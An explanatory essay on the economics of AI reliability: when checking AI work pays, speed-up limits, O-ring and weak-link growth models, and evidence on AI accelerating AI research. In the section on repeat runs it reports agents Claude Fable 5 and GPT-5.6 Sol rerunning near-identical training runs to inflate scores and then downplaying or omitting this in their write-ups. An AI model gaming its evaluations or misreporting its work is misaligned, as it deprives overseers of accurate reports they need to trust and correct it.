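Each tenfold rise in the cost of an error adds about one nine to both thresholds. A cheaper check makes weak systems more useful but also raises the reliability needed to drop the check. If the check cost 2 instead of 20, delegation would be worthwhile with an AI that succeeded only 7% of the time, but dropping the check would require 99.98% success instead of 99.8%.

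AI needs to be more reliable to replace people than to assist them. Rabanser and colleagues say that tools which assist people get a reliability "discount" because someone reviews the output. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name is annoying, but an agent that runs an industrial plant erratically is unacceptable. In the example, the AI becomes a steadily cheaper assistant as it improves from 25% to 99.8%, but the company should keep the person who checks it throughout that range.

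### How much faster checked work can get

If checking takes 20% of the time the task used to take, and a person redoes the failures, the speed-up in human time is

1 ÷ (0.2 + failure rate)

Work goes 1.4 times as fast at 50% success, 3.3 times at 90%, and 4.8 times at 99%, but never more than 5 times. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% therefore adds much less speed than reaching 90%, and further improvements add almost nothing unless they allow the company to check less.

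*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) makes the same calculation for OpenAI's models, using professional tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the experts. After including the time for an expert to review each result and redo the unsatisfactory ones, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. With GPT-4o, it would have been slower.

An expert took 404 minutes on the average task, and reviewing the model's work took 109. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that review time therefore limits GPT-5's speed-up to a factor of 3.6, however good its work is. On the same figures, the speed-up would be 2.6 if experts accepted a model's work 90% of the time, and 3.4 if they accepted it 99% of the time.

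The figure of 1.12 is probably too low, because it counts GPT-5 as successful only when graders preferred its work to the expert's, which happened 39% of the time. Other experts who reviewed the losing deliverables most often called them acceptable but not as good, and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only that 29%, the speed-up would be at least 2.2. But about 3% of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. These could be as much as 1.8% of all GPT-5's work, so without checking, catastrophic errors alone might have kept GPT-5 below two nines (99% reliability).

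A sensible reviewer would also spend less time checking a more reliable system. In Lijo's model, a reviewer is more likely to find an error the longer they look, with diminishing returns, and the best time to spend is

checking time = m × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

where m is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The threshold is m divided by the difference between the cost of an undetected error and the cost of a repair. If m is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an undetected error costs 600, the threshold is 0.85%. Above it, every tenfold cut in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking. But the share of finished work with an undetected error stays at 0.85%, because the reviewer uses the improvement to work faster. If people behave this way, a company could switch to a much better model and see no fall in the errors that reach its customers.

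Lijo tested parts of this model with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were common, but it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, so the model's smooth formula fit its behavior poorly. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error but the true rate was 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the reviewer was given the true rate. A company that overestimates its AI's reliability can therefore lose more than it saves, and measuring the true error rate takes a lot of checking. To show with 95% confidence that an AI fails less than 0.2% of the time, the company in the first example would need to check about 1,500 tasks and find no failures.

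### Reorganizing work around errors

A company can also arrange its work so that one check covers several steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. The AI can do several in a row, and a person checks only the last result. If that result is wrong, the AI repeats all of those steps.

This can make it worthwhile to give the AI a step it does badly. In one example, an AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Taken alone, the middle step would be cheaper for a person to do than for an AI whose work is checked. But the company spends least by giving the AI all three steps and checking once, which costs 15.6, compared with 35.4 if it decides on each step separately. The AI completes the whole chain correctly only about a quarter of the time, but checking each attempt costs 4.

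Extra nines of reliability help far more in this model than under the fixed limit of 5. The next table shows the chain length that uses the least human time, including the time spent checking failed attempts, if all steps are equally reliable and every check takes the same time regardless of chain length.

| Success rate per step | Steps per check | Chains that succeed | Human time per step, as a share of one check |
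|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 29% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% | 0.27% |

Each additional nine of reliability makes the best chain ten times longer and cuts human time per step to a tenth. This result assumes that checking the product of 1,000 steps takes no longer than checking the product of ten. That is roughly true of a program with a good test suite or a proof in Lean. It is much less plausible for a research report, where a mistake in an early step may leave no trace in the final text. If checking time grows in proportion to the length of the chain, longer chains don't reduce checking time per step, and the speed-up is limited again. Demirer and colleagues also assume that steps fail independently and that extra AI attempts cost nothing.

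Their evidence on actual use fits the model. The steps that AI performs are adjacent in a workflow more often than they would be by chance. But a language model supplied the order of the steps for most occupations, and the pattern doesn't show how reliable the chains are.

Making errors less costly can substitute for a tenfold reduction in the failure rate. If a company cuts the cost of an undetected error from 10,000 to 1,000 by holding payments for a day so that it can reverse them, it can drop the check at a 97.8% success rate instead of 99.8%.

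The first calculation ignored human mistakes. If a person makes a costly error on 5% of tasks, doing the work by hand costs an average of 600 rather than 100, and an unchecked AI is cheaper above about 94% success. In general, the AI can fail about one percentage point more often than the person and still be cheaper. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out bad human work and the time spent reviewing it, which makes AI look worse.

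Human error is a weaker reason to remove the check. When a check costs 20 and can prevent a loss of 10,000, dropping a perfect checker is worthwhile only if the AI's failure rate is below 0.2%. If the checker misses half of the AI's errors, that threshold is still only 0.4%.

In a study of consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyzes, the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without AI were right only 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it finished 30% sooner, saving 11.5 minutes each, but were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

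### Jobs in which every task must go well

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output is the product of the quality of every task:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If output is proportional to the product of task qualities, ten tasks at 99% quality give 90% of maximum output. If one of them drops to 50%, output falls to 46%. Improving a single task from 90% to 99% adds 3.5 percentage points of output when the other nine are at 90%, and 8.2 points when they are at 99%. An organization that already does most things well therefore gains the most from fixing its weakest task and loses the most by giving a task to an unreliable machine. The economist David Autor, quoted in the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), similarly concludes that automating some steps raises the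 value of the remaining human steps.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the time saved on the remaining tasks and does them better. In the version that Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains, the quality of a task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. If a machine takes over k of n tasks, output changes by a factor of

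(machine quality ÷ original human quality)^k × (n ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

In a job with ten tasks, automating one raises output even if the machine does it only 39% as well as the worker did, because the worker can spend the freed time on the other nine and do each 11% better. Replacing the worker altogether is much harder. A worker with one task left spends all their time on it and does it ten times as well as when they had ten tasks, so output falls unless the machine matches that. The firm might accept lower output to save the wage.

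The 39% figure is too optimistic if quality means the chance of getting a task right, because that chance can't exceed 100%. If the worker was already right 95% of the time, perfecting the other nine tasks would make up for the machine's errors only if the machine was at least 63% as good as the worker. If the worker was right 99% of the time, the machine would have to be at least 91% as good. Freeing up people's time therefore does little to compensate for an unreliable machine in work they already do reliably.

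Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually. In a separate essay, *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that firms can redesign jobs around the work that remains. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, for example, one radiologist might concentrate on consulting with physicians while a specialist monitors the model. Forecasts based on today's job descriptions would miss these changes.

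### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply Kremer's idea of weak links to the whole economy, but their model concerns how much of each task gets done, not how well. A weak link is a task that limits total output because too little of it gets done, usually because people still do it and they improve slowly. Firms switch a task from labor to machines when machines become the cheaper option. The production equations have no error rate, so the forecast of slow growth would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake. Unreliability could enter the model only indirectly, by making machines less productive.

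The important assumption is that more of one task does little to make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Jones and Tonetti set below one. With ten equal tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited output of one task raises total output by only 11%. Unlimited output of five tasks doubles the total and of nine multiplies it by ten, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

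In their preliminary simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will not accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation than Jones does, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

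These models matter for the reliability argument mainly because checking AI's work is itself a task, and people may remain slow at it. This is the central claim of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026). The paper models the cost of automating work as falling exponentially, while human time limits how far the cost of checking can fall. That limit is an assumption about the future, and mathematics is already an exception, since the proof checker Lean can check millions of lines that no person reads.

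Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy unchecked systems when checking is expensive, rather than simply automate more slowly, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the harm. The same can happen inside a company. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a worker who bears only part of the loss from errors may rationally check too little, and that a small change in ability can cause an abrupt switch from delegating with checks to delegating without them.

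Suppose that, in the first example, the AI succeeds 98% of the time and the worker personally bears 1,000 of the 10,000 that an undetected error costs. Skipping the check lowers the worker's average cost from 27 to 25, but raises the full average cost, including the employer's share, from 27 to 205. In that case, low reliability would make automation wasteful but would not necessarily slow it.

### Which numbers researchers have measured

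| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cost and speed of an AI attempt | Patwardhan and colleagues measured both for OpenAI's models |
| Time a person needs | Experts estimated their own times, and other experts reviewed the estimates |
| Time a check takes | GDPval has grading times, but its graders compared at least two pieces of work |
| How often AI work is good enough | GDPval measured which work experts preferred, which is not an error rate |
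| Share of errors a checker catches | GDPval's calculation assumes all of them, and Lijo's experiment tested one AI reviewer |
| Which tasks machines have taken over | Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research and call the measurement "heroic" |
| Cost of an undetected error | The values here and in Lijo's model are illustrations |

The 20% assumed for checking in the speed-up calculation is therefore realistic for long professional tasks, where GDPval's figure was 27%, but it could be far too high for code with good tests. The cost of an undetected error has the weakest evidence, yet it has the largest effect on how many nines of reliability unchecked work needs. A wrong dose in a prescription can easily cost 1,000 times as much as a typo in an internal memo, which alone raises the requirement by three nines.

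## How much error AI research can tolerate

How reliable an AI system has to be depends on which part of AI research it does, because an unnoticed mistake can waste a few cents of computing time or several months of a company's work. A researcher who asks for 100 ideas loses little if 99 of them are useless. But a company that trains its next large model on wrongly prepared data may never find out how much better the model could have been.

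### When errors come to light

| Stage | How soon an error shows | What it costs | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | When someone tests the idea | One small experiment | The experiment |
| Writing code | Seconds if the code crashes, months if it runs but does the wrong thing | A rerun, or every result that used the code | Tests, review, comparison with known results |
| Running experiments | Hours or days | Computing time | Logs and repeat runs |
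| Interpreting results | Often only when someone builds on them | All the work that relied on them | Repeat runs and other researchers |
| Choosing a large training run | Weeks, months or never | Up to the whole run, plus the delay | Smaller trial runs |
| Deployment | Minutes to months | Harm to users, and repairs | Gradual release, monitoring, complaints |

The times and costs are rough, but they vary so much that no single number of nines can apply to all of AI research.

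A mistake that is easy to fix at one stage of research can do more harm at the next. In a test by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they could write, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. One rerun would have fixed this. But as Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Astra treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. No error message would have warned anyone who relied on that finding that it was wrong.

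### Searching with a cheap score

Errors matter least when a program can score each attempt quickly, because a bad attempt wastes only the time it took to generate and score. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores every version, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It also sped up an operation used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

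In March 2026 Karpathy let a coding agent adjust the training of a small language model for about two days. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by 11%. A 3% success rate would be unacceptable in customer service, but here it was enough to produce an improvement about every two and a half hours.

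A search like this works even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, because 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Whether that is practical depends on what each attempt costs. At Karpathy's success rate, each improvement takes 35 experiments, which would cost $3.5 million at $100,000 per experiment.

When scores are noisy, some useless changes will look good by chance. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes, of which 10 help, and the test passes all 10 but also 5% of the rest. Only 17% of the changes that pass are useful. Testing those 60 or so again raises the share to 80%, and a third round on the dozen that remain raises it to 99%. The two extra rounds add only 7% to the number of tests. Repetition can therefore remove random errors from a search with few extra tests, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the test itself. Astra's experiment, for example, would have failed in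 the same way every time it was run with the same token budget.

Repeat runs can also mislead if the agent reports only the best one. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be 1.9 points too high on average. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that exploited this. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new post-training method. The target was the gain from a method in a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

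At equal training time, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

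Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the paper's method but gave up after several experiments had negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, remains a bottleneck. The comparison is harsh, though, because the target was a published success, while most human attempts to invent a training method also fail and go unpublished.

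### Large training runs

Developers can't afford to find out what works by trial and error on their largest models. Suppose a new model combines 50 changes that all did well in small trials, and each has an independent 1% chance of a hidden fault. The chance that none of them has a fault is 61%. Cutting the risk per change to 0.1% raises that chance to 95%, so this is one stage of AI research where going from 99% to 99.9% reliability makes a big difference.

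Many faults would waste some of a training run's computing power without ruining the run. These are hard to notice because nobody knows how well the model would have done without them. If a fault does show up in small trials, engineers can find the one bad change among 50 in about six trials by testing half of the remaining changes each time.

However, some effects appear only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. An automated search on small models would undervalue the design. Davidson accepts that this counts against an intelligence explosion but expects the effect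 to be small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

A research program with several lines of work can survive a long failure in one of them, and OpenAI may be an example. gw (2026), in the forum post *gw's Shortform*, calls it basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before 2026. If so, human researchers made a very expensive mistake, or a series of them, and unreliable AI was not the cause. Yet OpenAI's models kept improving. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

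### OpenAI's loss record

The evidence for that stall, and for a rapid recovery, comes from pretraining losses that OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also proposes that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated. It is the average, over all tokens (short pieces of text), of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of L therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L).

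The losses in this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's post.

| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

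*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Starting from GPT-4's level of 40%, the typical probability would rise to 41% in a year at the old rate and to 47% at the new rate.

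The factor of seven depends on comparing the recent fall with a period when loss barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4 did almost three years earlier. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average, and the recent pace is less than three times that. Loss also fell sharply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when AI systems could do very little research.

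gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact. It fits the timing, because OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

Some of the fall might be an artifact of measurement. The test data are a small set of text from OpenAI's own codebase, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

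Other measures of capability show no such jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from December 5 on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two capability indexes did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures only how well a base model predicts text, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean AI research as a whole is moving seven times as fast.

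None of this shows how much of the fall AI caused. The record doesn't separate people's work from that of AI agents, and Raschka notes that it doesn't show how much computing power went into each model. Better data may also have played a large part. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports small-scale experiments in which improvements in public training data between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so OpenAI seems to expect that the larger breakthroughs are still to come.

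### How much AI speeds up research

The evidence about AI's contribution at Anthropic is better, although outsiders can't see most of it. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

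Anthropic's researchers would have to be working far more than twice as fast to produce that result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If algorithms account for all of the doubling, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Discovering them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and labor is the only one that has sped up,

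speed-up in discoveries = √(speed-up in labor)

so discoveries that come 2.5 times as fast require labor to be 6.25 times as fast. Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find and arrives at a very uncertain figure of about 10 times. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

Other explanations would give AI less of the credit. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration (Tadepalli, 2026)* argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. The next table applies it to discoveries coming 2.5 times as fast as before.

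| Growth in computing power for experiments, beyond the old trend | Speed-up in labor needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 times |
| Doubled | 3.0 times |
| As much as labor | 2.5 times |

A different objection comes from nostalgebraist's Shortform, a series of forum posts. OpenAI's progress on a public capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024. That year it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps simply because it adopted the same reasoning training later. METR credits AI mainly with sustaining the faster pace in 2026 and accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment.

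Figures on code are consistent with METR's assessment. METR's *Notes* reports that Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), used a standard economic model to estimate that this would speed up research by 2.8 times (8^0.5) if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which critics of AI reliability would question.

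Self-reported gains from AI deserve even more caution. METR (2026) cites estimates of about 4x from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview and about 2x from METR's own work, and says both come with strong cautions. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People may also confuse speed with value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about value instead of speed, because AI can lead researchers to do extra work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard.

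Controlled trials would be more convincing, but they have become hard to run. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, while newer ones speed them up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Some developers now refuse to take part, or withhold tasks, because they don't want to do that work without AI, so the trials probably underestimate the benefit.

### Work judged as a whole

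METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. In one METR study from March 2026, software project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. At that rate, an agent that passed the tests 80% of the time would produce usable changes only about 40% of the time.

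Maintainers may reject a correct change because of its style or because the code would be hard to maintain, but a person still has to spend time on it.

Epoch tested six models on a wider range of research work, giving them 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that a result meeting 65% of the requirements is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. The agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

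Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

The October results make AI look slightly worse than it is, because Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers remove tasks as soon as AI can do them, a test will always show AI failing, no matter how much work AI has taken over. The average scores also don't show whether the agents made occasional slips or lacked the judgment the tasks required.

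Such results can change quickly. On GDPx, a harder benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields including AI self-improvement and alignment, the top score was 12% at launch on November 1. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks lowered the leading models' scores.

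Errors also get past human reviewers into published research. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Those papers were about 1% of the accepted total, and several reviewers had read each one. An invented reference rarely changes a paper's result, so the direct damage is small. But the invented references show how little of a paper reviewers check, since anyone can look up a reference in seconds, while finding a bug in an experiment may take days.

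### Whether unreliability would limit an intelligence explosion

People who expect unreliability to hold back AI research argue that an AI running a long project alone would make too many mistakes, and that people would have to check everything it did. Owen and Bye's experiment supports the second point. They say that the agents' misleading claims forced researchers to check every result, which reduces the value of using AI for research. The experiment supports the first point less well. Even with perfect reporting, the agents would have achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, mainly because they lacked good ideas and the skill to carry them out. More consistent agents with the same ideas would have done little better.

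The need for human checks could still limit the speed of research. If checking AI work took 27% as long as the work originally took people, as it did in GDPval, a tenfold speed-up would be impossible. Similarly, if engineers used to spend a tenth of their time reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take 80% of their time.

The speed-ups at Anthropic may therefore mean that tests and other models now do most of the checking, that people check less carefully, or that the reports are exaggerated. The speed-up can continue if the automatic checks work well, but if people are just checking less carefully, errors may be building up in the code and results that later research depends on.

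Those who disagree argue that AI has already sped up research despite its mistakes. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound as better models speed up work on their successors, and says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. If METR is right about AI's contribution, AI research can go twice as fast without many nines of reliability. But people were directing and checking the work in that period, so the finding can't show what would happen if there were far more AI agents than people could supervise.

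Research could still speed up greatly without full automation. If AI did 90% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go up to ten times as fast, given enough computing power for experiments. Near-perfect reliability would matter for going beyond that. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois says recent progress feels sudden because AI tools became reliable enough to be useful in practice. This suggests that reliability did hold AI back for a time, but also that the level needed to start speeding up research was fairly low.

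Capability research also has a partial safeguard, because many false results are discarded once someone tries to use them. A training trick that doesn't work won't improve the next model, so a developer can drop it. Safety research has less of this protection. If an AI agent wrongly concludes that a model is honest, the model's benchmark scores and pretraining loss won't reveal the mistake. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which Anthropic teaches its models to be honest and harmless. Unreliable AI agents could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research.

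AI companies might respond by deliberately slowing down. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He describes Pachocki's proposal that each company commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it has reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Under such a commitment, failing to reach a milestone would slow AI progress even if error-prone systems could do the research.
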